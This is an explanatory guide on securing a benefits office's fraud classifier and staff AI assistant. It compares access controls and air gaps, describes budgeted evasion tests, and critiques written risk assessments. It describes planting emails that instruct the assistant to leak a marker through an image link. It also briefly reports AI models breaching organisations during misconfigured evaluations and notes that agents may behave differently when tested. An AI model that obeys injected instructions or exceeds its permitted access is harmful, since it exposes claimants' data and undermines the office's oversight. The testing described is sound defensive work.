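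The UK government has a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* applies it to several scenarios, including a local council's chatbot and a fraud-detection model. In April 2025, ETSI, a European standards body, published a specification based on the Code. That December, ETSI turned the specification into a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

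The standard requires developers to apply controls such as query limits if they offer a model's interface to "external customers or collaborators". The office doesn't offer its model to outsiders, so it could comply with that clause and still let a clerk make unlimited queries. Other clauses do cover internal systems, including one that requires suitable access controls for models and data.

The US standards institute NIST is writing overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. Its outline for predictive models (NIST, 2026) includes a use case much like the classifier, in which a model screens job applications from the public and learns from later hiring decisions. The outline contains only sample controls, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence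 Systems* to follow an executive order on terminology. The project page listed no overlay newer than the January outline.

### The controls compared

| Control | How it works | What it stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff identity and roles | Each person and program has its own login and only the access it needs | Most use of stolen passwords; access outside a role | Dishonest staff acting within their role | Security keys and keeping roles up to date |
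| Per-document permissions | The assistant searches only files that the person asking may open | Access to other officers' cases, including through an injected email | Files that the person may open | Keeping permissions correct on every file |
| Rate limits | Each account gets a fixed number of queries a day | Long searches for evasion or extraction | Attacks that need few queries or use many accounts | Interruptions for busy staff |
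| Coarser outputs | The scoring tool shows a band or decision instead of an exact score | The quickest score-based attacks | Slower attacks that use decisions | Less information for officers |
| Network segmentation | A firewall admits traffic only from named machines | Direct queries from other computers | Hostile data that a named machine passes on | A firewall change for each new connection |
| Egress control | Systems can send data only to approved addresses | Most data theft through links and images | Leaks through approved services or staff replies; false summaries | Handling requests for new addresses |
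| Air gap | No network connects the system to the outside | Remote queries and direct outward connections | Hostile files and insiders | Manual transfers, late patches and extra hardware |
| Signed models and data | Software checks a file's signature before using it | Changes made after signing | Anything harmful that was there before signing | Managing keys and signing each new version |
| Logging | The system records queries, answers and changes | Nothing directly, but staff can spot and investigate attacks | Attacks that nobody looks for | Storage, privacy risks and reading time |
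| Human review of sampled decisions | Officers recheck randomly chosen claims | Widespread evasion or poisoning | Rare attacks and altered claims that look honest | Officers' time |

### Controls on access

NSA recommends login methods that resist phishing. One example is a physical key that responds only to the genuine login page, so a fake page captures nothing useful. In the earlier example, the office had an 87% chance of at least one stolen login a year. If keys make nine in ten of those thefts useless, each person's risk falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the office's falls to

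1 − 0.9995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Two $30 keys for each person would cost $24,000. Keys don't help against a clerk who sells scores, because the clerk is using their own login.

The NSA also recommends two-person control for model weights, so that nobody can open the file alone. At the office, every member of the data team and every IT administrator can currently read the weights. Two-person control would force a dishonest insider to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. It would also slow repairs when only one administrator is on duty.

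Programs need roles too. NIST suggests giving every training process and monitoring program its own identity, and limiting each service account to particular data and models. The forgotten account from the contractor's test script would then give access only to the scoring tool, though the office would still have to notice the account and delete it.

Permissions can also go out of date while a system is running. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against checking them only when an agent starts, because an attacker can then use an approval that should have expired. An assistant should check permissions for each request, so that if an officer moves from housing claims to disability claims at noon, it stops opening housing files for them immediately.

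NIST's list of possible controls includes restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The office can't restrict the sources, since anyone may claim, but it can restrict the formats. A form that accepts rent only as a whole number between 0 and 5,000 leaves no room for a written instruction. An instruction could still be written in the "other information" box, so the office could keep that box's contents out of the assistant's searches, though officers would then have to read them themselves.

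Even organisations that follow a recognised baseline may lack egress control. NIST's outline includes a control for preventing data theft across a system's boundary, but its standard set for systems of moderate importance does not.

### Signatures, logs and sampled reviews

A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. The office could sign its training data each year, after the data team has prepared it, and have the training software reject any other version. This would catch label changes an administrator made afterwards, but not false claims, which would already be in the data when the team signed it.

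The NSA adds that an organisation should inspect a new model in a separate development area before using it, and keep a known good version to return to. It should also store its models' hashes securely, because an intruder who can change both a model and its recorded hash can make them match.

Logs are useful only if someone reads them. ETSI's standard requires operators to log what users and systems do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. If the assistant answers 8,000 questions a day and each record is 20 kilobytes, a year of logs is about 40 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Reading 1% of the records at a minute each would take 80 minutes a day and cost about $10,000 a year at $30 an hour. Choosing unusual records instead of random ones would make better use of that time.

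Logs also need protection, because the classifier's log contains everything needed to train a copy of it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no permission to write to logs, so that a hijacked agent can't erase the record of its actions. Separate software should record what the agent does.

Random reviews of claims work much better against large schemes than small ones. Suppose officers recheck 2% of claims, chosen without regard to their scores. The chance that they pick at least one of five altered claims is

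1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

but for a fraud ring that files 250 claims to poison the classifier, it is over 99%. If officers would recognise only half of the ring's claims as suspicious, the chance of catching at least one is still 92%.

Rechecking 2,000 claims at an hour each would cost $60,000 a year. The officers should work from the original documents and shouldn't see the score, because a low score might persuade them that a claim is honest.

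### Comparing costs and savings

We can assume that the office's estimate of $200 to $320,000 a year for file theft caused by an email describes the assistant without egress control. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $8,000, but rare large losses raise the average to about $100,000.

Egress control that lowers the chance of data getting out from 0.9 to 0.05 prevents about 94% of the loss. If it costs $15,000 a year, it breaks even at an exposure of about $16,000. The true exposure is probably lower than that, so the control will probably cost more than it saves. It is still worth buying on average because the exposure could be much higher.

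Savings from different controls overlap. Suppose per-document permissions would prevent 80% of the same thefts. On their own they would save about $80,000 a year, but if egress control had already removed most of the loss, they would save only about $4,500. But they also stop officers from browsing files through the assistant, which egress control doesn't. The office should therefore add up a control's savings across every attack it affects, and recalculate them each time it adds another control.

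### What an air gap changes

An air gap removes attacks that need a live connection. An outsider with a stolen password can't log in from home, and loading an image in the assistant's answer can't send a name to an attacker's server. An intruder who has taken over the office's web server can't reach the classifier from there.

With the gap, the office still has to move data in and out. The classifier scores 100,000 claims a year, or about 400 each working day, so someone would have to carry the claims in and the scores out every day. If that took two hours a day, it would cost about $15,000 a year.

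Every transfer risks an attack, because a drive can bring in malicious software as well as false claims. That software can then hide data on an outgoing drive. The office can make hiding data harder by allowing only a short file of claim numbers and scores to leave, and having a separate computer check that the file contains nothing else.

Patches also arrive late, after about two weeks on average if the office carries them in once a month. The delay matters less than on a connected system because fewer attackers can reach an unpatched flaw. But if the flaw is in the software that opens claimants' attachments, a hostile attachment can exploit it without a network connection. Urgent patches therefore need a faster route, such as a special transfer within a day.

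The assistant would be much harder to isolate. Its language model runs in the supplier's private cloud, so the office would have to install and maintain a model on its own hardware. Staff ask the assistant 8,000 questions a day and would need computers on the isolated network, and the office would have to copy mail and case files onto that network. The 400 staff would still have access, so an air gap would not stop a dishonest clerk or someone who sits down at an unlocked computer.

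Two weaker measures provide some of the same protection. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, could bring claims and patches to the classifier continuously without giving an intruder a way to send data back through it. The scores would need a separate way out. The NSA also recommends being able to disconnect all incoming connections to an AI system during a serious incident. This has little effect on normal use, but it helps only after someone has noticed the attack.

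Segmentation and egress control are a better choice for this office than an air gap. An air gap makes more sense for a system whose secrets would be very valuable to a capable attacker and whose inputs come from a few trusted people. For example, a drug company might isolate a model trained on unpublished research if only a dozen of its chemists use it.

### Testing blocked routes from inside

The easiest test is to check whether the blocked routes are actually blocked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, which shows why an organisation should verify isolation instead of assuming it.

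The office can divide its systems into six zones: the public internet, staff computers, the case-handling server, the classifier, the assistant's server and the supplier's cloud. These zones have 30 possible connections between them, counting each direction separately. The office writes down which ones should be open and then tries all 30, starting each attempt from a machine in the zone where that connection begins, because a scan from outside would miss many of them.

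Testers should try several kinds of traffic, including web requests, email and name lookups. A name lookup finds the numerical address of a website, and many firewalls let lookups through even though they can carry small amounts of data. The test should also include some connections that are expected to succeed. If those fail, the testing program is probably broken, and its "blocked" results are not evidence that the firewall works.

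Testers can easily miss the user's browser and the wireless hardware on air-gapped machines. An officer's browser can leak data even if the assistant's server can't, so testers should make the assistant display an image from an outside server that the office controls, then check that server's log. On an air-gapped machine, they should look for working wireless adapters. NSA recommends disabling any communication hardware the machine doesn't need.

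Blocked attempts should also appear in the office's own logs. If they don't, nobody would notice an attacker trying the same routes.

### Starting from a clerk's account

In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with an account or machine inside the network, so they don't spend time on getting in. NSA recommends planning on the assumption that a breach has happened or will happen. The office could give testers an ordinary clerk's login and laptop for a week, and ask them to:

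- open a case file outside the clerk's caseload, directly or through the assistant
- obtain 41 scores for made-up claims
- copy the classifier's weights or its log
- change the assistant's system prompt
- send a harmless marked file to a server outside.

For each goal, the office records whether the testers succeeded and how long it took anyone to notice. Only a few managers should know about the test, or the security staff will be unusually alert. If the testers collect 41 scores on the first morning and nobody asks about them by Friday, the office has failed both to prevent the collection and to detect it.

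The testers should then repeat the test from a service account and from the supplier's support login, which may give access to different systems. ETSI recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system. Two outside testers at $1,000 a day each would cost $10,000 for a five-day week. The office's own staff would be cheaper but might share the mistaken beliefs behind the access map.

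### Attacking the classifier on a realistic budget

Testers of the classifier should have the same access as a particular attacker. With unlimited queries, they would underestimate how well the system resists claimants, and with no information, they would overestimate it.

| Attacker | What the testers receive | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One claimant | The claim form and public guidance | Two claims a year |
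| Members of the online forum | 600 sets of answers with payment times | Two claims a year per member |
| A clerk | The scoring tool | 200 queries a day |
| A claimant with a leaked copy | The weights and the list of features | Unlimited tries on the copy, then two claims |

Suppose the office chooses 300 past claims that the classifier referred to an officer and investigators found to be fraudulent. Testers acting as forum members get one attempt at each claim. They may change only the 15 features that a claimant controls, and the altered claim must still pay the claimant something. The office runs the altered claims through a separate copy of the classifier, so none leads to a payment or enters next year's training data.

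If 30 of the 300 altered claims now pass, the success rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. A second set with random but plausible changes provides a comparison. If 8% of those pass, the testers' knowledge added little, and many of the claims were probably close to the threshold already.

The 10% applies only to claims that the classifier would otherwise have referred. If it already misses 40% of fraudulent claims, the alterations cause it to miss 10% of the remaining 60%, or about 6% of all attacks. The office's earlier guess was 5% to 50%. With the measured figure, the yearly exposure from evasion falls from $3,000–$840,000 to about $1,400–$250,000. About four-fifths of the remaining uncertainty, measured as variance, comes from the number of attacks, which this test can't measure.

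These figures also depend on the testers being about as skilled as real claimants. The office could invite a former fraud officer to take part, since the phishing contest suggested that subject knowledge can replace many queries.

### Planting marked documents

The assistant needs a different test, because its attackers write documents. The office can plant harmless documents that each contain a unique marker, such as a made-up reference number, and then see where the markers appear. Three kinds are useful:

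- A false case file, stored where a particular officer has no access. If the officer asks about it and the marker appears in the answer, the permissions have failed.
- An email that tells the assistant to include the marker in its summary. If the marker appears as instructed, the assistant has followed an outsider's instruction.
- An email that tells the assistant to put the marker in the address of an image on the office's own outside test server. If the server receives the marker, data can get out.

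In the second and third kinds, the instruction should describe the marker in pieces, for example as two halves to join. Otherwise an accurate summary of the email might contain the marker, and the test would count that summary as a successful attack.

The planted documents should look like normal mail. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a marker such as "SECURITY-TEST-01" could affect the result. Testers should list every document they plant and remove them all afterwards, along with any summaries of them that officers have saved.

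Testers should also record whether the assistant retrieved each planted email. Suppose 100 planted emails cause no harm, but the assistant retrieved only 20 of them. The other 80 did not test whether the model would follow hostile instructions. An attacker who writes a long email covering many topics, as the EchoLeak researchers did, may get it retrieved much more often than the testers' emails were.

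### What a clean result shows

If n independent trials all fail to break a system, the attacks' true success rate p could still be above zero. As with an audit that finds no attacks, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, using ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p.

After 100 clean trials, the success rate may therefore still be 3%. If an attacker then sends 50 hostile documents, the chance that at least one works is

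1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of trials.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that at least one of 50 documents works, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower. But an office that wants to be confident that 50 emails have at most a 5% chance of success needs about 3,000 clean trials. A script can run that many on a copy of the assistant, as long as the copy has the same settings and permissions.

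If one of the n trials succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n. After fixing the problem, the office should restart its count from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers write ten emails and try each one ten times. If the wording alone decides whether an attack works, they have run only ten useful trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 3%. Repeating an email still helps, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, but testers learn more from new wordings and new types of document. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that current evaluations of agents can give different results after small changes in wording.

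Even 3,000 independent trials measure only the success rate of the testers' own documents. Suppose that one wording in 200 works reliably. A test of 100 random wordings would miss every working one about 61% of the time. An adaptive attacker with another copy of the supplier's model could try 200 or more wordings on it and send only one that works. That wording might fail against the deployed system, where the system prompt and documents are different, but the 3/n bound doesn't limit its chance of success.

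Testers can reduce this problem by adapting too. They should know which filters the office uses, practise on a copy and spend most of their attempts improving the emails that came closest to working. The formula no longer applies to the results, because each trial depends on the ones before it, but they are better evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The office needs both kinds of test, and even together they can't rule out a method nobody has thought of. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Machine learning principles* that complete security can't be guaranteed, because attackers keep developing new techniques.

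### Changes that require a retest

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. NSA recommends a full evaluation whenever an organisation switches to a different version of a model, and ETSI says that developers should treat a major update as a new model. NIST notes that even minor changes to a predictive system's configuration can significantly alter the model's behaviour. It proposes scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data processing, and at regular intervals.

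| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new version of the assistant's language model | Marked documents |
| A retrained classifier | The budgeted attack, including altered claims that worked before |
| A new system prompt or filter | Marked documents |
| A new source of documents or type of file, such as scanned letters | Marked documents of that type |
| A new tool for the assistant, such as sending email | Marked documents and the assumed-breach test |
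| A new firewall rule, approved address or remote login | Blocked routes and the assumed-breach test |
| New staff roles or merged teams | Marked case files and the assumed-breach test |
| More detailed scores, or faster payment of low-scoring claims | The budgeted attack |
| A security incident or a newly published attack | Every test of the affected route |

Some changes happen without any decision by the office. Accounts accumulate, staff change jobs and temporary firewall rules stay in place. The office could run the automated check of blocked routes every week and the assumed-breach test once a year.

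The supplier might also update the language model without telling the office. ETSI recommends that developers help operators prepare for changes by offering previews and access to specific versions. The office could ask for a fixed version and advance notice in its contract. It could also run the same 20 marked documents through the assistant every night and investigate if the answers change noticeably. This may reveal an unannounced update, but 20 clean trials leave an upper bound of about 14%, so the office would still have to repeat the full test on the new version.

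## Judging an institution's written risk assessment

Board members, auditors and journalists rarely see an organisation's access table or test results. To judge whether anyone could attack an internal AI system, they usually have only a written risk assessment, which may be one line in a spreadsheet. They can still check whether the stated reasons support the rating. Sometimes a low rating is correct for a reason that nobody wrote down, and the organisation then won't know which later changes would make the rating wrong.

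### What the frameworks require

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which departments received in September, sets out a process in which a team from several professions lists possible risks under nine headings, including security. The security questions include "Who are the new threat actors?" and whether the system creates new ways to attack the organisation from outside or inside. A careful team would describe what each attacker can reach, but a team could also answer the first question with just "criminals".

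The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two scores.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact, if measured as financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

Very different risks can get the same score. A 90% chance of losing £5,000 scores 5 × 1 = 5, and so does a 4% chance of losing £2 million, although the expected losses are £4,500 and £80,000. The likelihood scale also has no time period. A 4% chance each year is "rare", but over ten years the chance is about 34%, which is "possible". A reviewer should ask what period a score covers.

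Departments can give some risks more weight than others. The UK government suggests, for example, that financial risks may matter less for an internal-facing system. Giving them less weight would be a mistake for the benefits office's fraud classifier, which helps decide who gets paid.

The toolkit also has a scale of risk appetite, or how much risk a department will accept. The security row names data poisoning, prompt injection and "perturbation attacks" (evasion attacks). But the wording for its three most tolerant levels is almost identical, so a claim that a risk is "within our risk appetite" means little unless the department has set its own measurable limit.

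The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, publishes an audit toolkit for organisations that use AI with personal data. Its security section, *Information security and integrity*, comes closer to requiring organisations to state what access an attacker has. The ICO expects organisations to carry out threat modelling that covers information flows and trust boundaries, and to take different measures against white-box and black-box attacks. It warns that an organisation without a full security assessment may breach Article 32 of the UK GDPR, which requires appropriate security for personal data.

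However, the ICO defines a black-box attacker as someone who can query the model and observe its outputs. A claimant can't do that, so a team that considered only the ICO's two cases could overlook claimants. The ICO also groups adversarial examples with attacks on privacy, whereas a dishonest claimant would use one to get money.

In the US, NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) asks organisations to evaluate and document a system's security, but lets them decide which attackers to consider. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) refers readers to one of its appendices for examples of risks specific to AI. NIST's preliminary draft of a companion document, the Cyber AI Profile (December 2025), applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI and lists outcomes such as identifying threats. An organisation could claim to have achieved these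 outcomes without stating what access anyone has.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. ATLAS helps assessors describe an attacker's access because it treats gaining access to a model as a separate stage of an attack. It distinguishes between querying a model directly, using a product that contains one, changing the physical surroundings that a model observes, and holding a full copy. A claimant who files a form, for example, is using a product that contains the classifier. Assessors can also use the catalogue to look for attacks they have missed, but it isn't an assessment form and doesn't show how likely each attack is. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also published a common vocabulary for such attacks, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against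 AI systems*.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, and it names poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't require anyone to state what access each attacker would have. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits a hacker better than a claimant or clerk, since claimants are allowed to file forms and clerks are allowed to use the scoring tool.

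The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The listed uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, so the 2028 date probably wouldn't apply to an office like the one in the example.

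### What published records contain

UK central government bodies must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template with a section on risks. *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, by the consultancy Tesseract, counts 136 records from 73 public bodies.

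Three of these records show how departments describe tools whose results go to staff:

- The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* covers an assistant with 143 users, which drafts lists of the ways people might defraud a government scheme.
- DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* covers two tools at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's main benefits department. They sort letters from the public and pick out people who may need urgent help.
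- DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* covers a model that flags benefit claimants' online messages if they suggest a risk of harm.

The sample is small, hand-picked and from one country. The Accelerator is a typical staff assistant, and the DWP tools resemble the benefits office's systems because both read what claimants write.

| Record | Protection cited | Outside content | Supplier | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
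| Public Sector Fraud Authority | Secure hosting, login, removal of personal data | Uploaded documents, as a privacy risk | Deloitte, with access terms | Names the team that can open stored data |
| DWP, letters | No internet connection, encryption, a security review | About 25,000 letters a day, but not as a risk | Accenture, with staff clearances | Vetted maintenance teams |
| DWP, messages | Secure environment, access by role | About 2 million messages a month, with unusual spelling as an accuracy risk | None | Access limited to analysts who need it |

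None of the three records mentions an adversarial attack on the model. Even if they were a random sample, that result would be consistent with up to 63% of all records mentioning one, so it can't show what departments usually do.

The official guidance may help explain the omission. An early version, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), suggests six categories of risk, and none is about attacks, although departments may add others. The only security threats in its fictional record for a school-admissions tool are unauthorised access and misuse of personal information. The response to the first is that few people have access and the supplier's staff have been vetted. The answers in the three real records are similar.

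The same guidance does recognise that a malicious user might change their behaviour to avoid triggering a fraud warning, but it gives this as a reason to publish less detail. The UK government also lets departments omit technical details that could help an attacker, while warning that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence".

A threat missing from a published assessment may appear in a private document. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told the Information Commissioner's Office that departments generally needn't publish anything exempt under access-to-information law. DWP also has a separate *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*. In a 2024 parliamentary answer, which Willison reproduces in *Prompt injection*, the government said it had assessed the risk of prompt injection through material from outside government.

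The public register may also be incomplete. In *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025), the ICO ruled that DWP could not withhold information about planned records simply because it intended to publish them later. And a published record isn't evidence that anyone has checked the tool's security. The UK government says it reviews each record for clear language and completed fields, and that this review is not an assurance exercise for the tool.

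### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask six questions about any internal system. The order matters, because the answers about access determine which tests are relevant.

1. Who writes the inputs? The answer should include people who can't connect to the system. DWP says its letter-reading tools have no connection to or from the internet, yet the public writes all 25,000 letters they read each day.

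2. Who sees the outputs? Some people see only an effect, such as a faster reply. Others would value the output itself. According to the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment (FRA) Accelerator*, the assistant simulates how fraudsters might exploit government schemes, so a leaked draft could help a real fraudster.

3. What enters by update? This covers software, models and training data, along with the people who supply them. The letter-reading tools use BART, a language model that anyone can download. An attacker could practise on their own copy, although they would have to guess DWP's labels and thresholds. The Accelerator raises a different issue. The Public Sector Fraud Authority says that Deloitte has no access to the data or the application, but Deloitte's consultants worked on the project with government laptops and logins. A reviewer should ask what those logins could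 open and whether they still work.

4. What can the system do? The letter-reading tools can only label letters and produce a list. Staff check the original letter before acting, the list doesn't affect anyone's benefits, and the usual casework continues. These facts support a low rating much better than the lack of an internet connection does. The risk still isn't zero. If a campaign group persuaded 500 people to send letters with phrases that trigger the scanner, and each took five minutes to check, staff would lose about 42 hours that people in real need might have required.

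5. What did the organisation test? DWP tested these tools on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, as well as public examples and two redacted letters, and reports no failures. By the rule for clean trials, 15 successes still allow an error rate of up to 18%. DWP doesn't say that any of the documents were written to fool the model. It did check the outputs by hand every day after deployment, which is better evidence about ordinary letters.

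6. When does the assessment lapse? The Accelerator's data protection assessment dates from 4 March 2025. The Public Sector Fraud Authority updated the public record in May 2026, and the tool now uses GPT-5.2, a model that didn't exist when officials approved the assessment. They may have reviewed it since, but the record gives no later date.

After these questions, the reviewer should pick one important statement and ask for proof. For example, if an organisation writes that only 20 people can open a system, it should be able to export the list of accounts the same day. The ICO similarly expects evidence that an organisation actually maintains the separation it describes for its development environments.

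### Two entries for the fraud classifier

Suppose that the benefits office's risk register contains this entry:

> Fraud classifier. Adversarial attack: internal, low risk.

The entry answers none of the six questions. "Internal" describes only who can connect to the classifier. The office could have written the same entry after testing the system for a month or without ever thinking about it. Applied to the assistant, the same words would contradict the UK government's *AI Insights Prompt Risks*, which warns that internal systems that communicate with generative AI are also potentially vulnerable.

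A better entry might read:

> We rate the risk of claimants evading the fraud classifier, trained in January 2026, as moderate. The public writes every claim. A claimant controls about 15 of the 40 features and sees only how soon payment arrives. Clerks can get scores for 200 claims a day. A low score sends a claim forward for payment, and officers recheck 2% of claims. Past claims and officers' decisions enter the model at each yearly retraining. In March 2026, testers with the information on a claimants' forum altered 300 fraudulent claims that the classifier had caught, and 30 (10%) passed. The classifier already misses about 40% of fraudulent claims, so about 6% of all attempts (10% of the other 60%) pass only because of altered answers. The average expected loss is $66,000 a year, with a 90% range of $1,400 to $250,000, but the number of attempts is a guess. Nobody has tested poisoning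 or a clerk's access. The head of claims owns this assessment, which expires on 31 January 2027, or earlier if the office retrains the model or changes what the scoring tool shows.

This takes less than a page, and a reviewer can challenge each part of it. The weakest number is the guess about attempts, so the reviewer should ask who made it. They might also refuse to accept "moderate" until someone has tested a clerk's access. The 2% recheck offers little protection against a handful of altered claims.

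The two entries could also produce very different scores on the government's scale. For simplicity, treat dollars as pounds. A loss of $66,000 has an impact score of 3. Someone who pictures an outsider connecting to the classifier might choose a likelihood of 1, for a total of 3. But if claimants make 100 attempts a year and 6% succeed because of the altered answers, as the entry estimates, the chance of at least one such success is

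1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

which has a likelihood score of 5 and gives a total of 15. With only ten attempts, the chance is 46%, and the total is 9. Most of the difference between 3 and 15 comes from which attacker the assessor had in mind, and the one-line entry doesn't say.

### When a short assessment is enough

Long assessments also have drawbacks. In its toolkit, the UK government asks more than 100 questions and advises teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely. An organisation that spent 40 hours assessing each of its 40 AI tools, at $30 an hour, would spend $48,000, mostly on tools that nobody has a reason to attack. Staff who have to fill in long forms for harmless tools may also start copying answers from one form to the next.

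The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* supports a more selective approach. The NCSC intends its principles to help people assess the specific threats to a system, not to serve as a checklist. It adds that many defences against attacks on machine learning may be imperfect or untested outside research, so a long list of countermeasures can make a system look safer than it is. The only treatment the government's toolkit suggests under security is such a list, which includes robust models, differential privacy and limits on queries. An assessor could copy this list into any entry without considering who might attack the system.

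Organisations can also reuse each other's work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Department for Business and Trade each published a record titled *Redbox* for the same staff assistant, whose code the Cabinet Office had released openly. A department that adopts such a tool could reuse an existing description of the tool's software and known flaws, but it would still have to work out for itself who can add documents and what its staff can open.

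For many tools, a few sentences are enough. The benefits office's model for forecasting next month's staffing could have this entry:

> The staffing forecast is low risk. The inputs are the office's own rota and leave records, and only the planning team can change them or see the results. A manager approves every rota, and a bad forecast would cost about a week of overtime. The rating needs review if the model starts using outside data or setting rotas by itself.

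The entry doesn't mention any tests, and it doesn't need to, because an insider would gain little by changing the inputs and a manager would probably notice a strange result. The entry took perhaps ten minutes to write. If the office later connects the model to an outside agency's booking system, whoever makes that change can see that the rating no longer holds.
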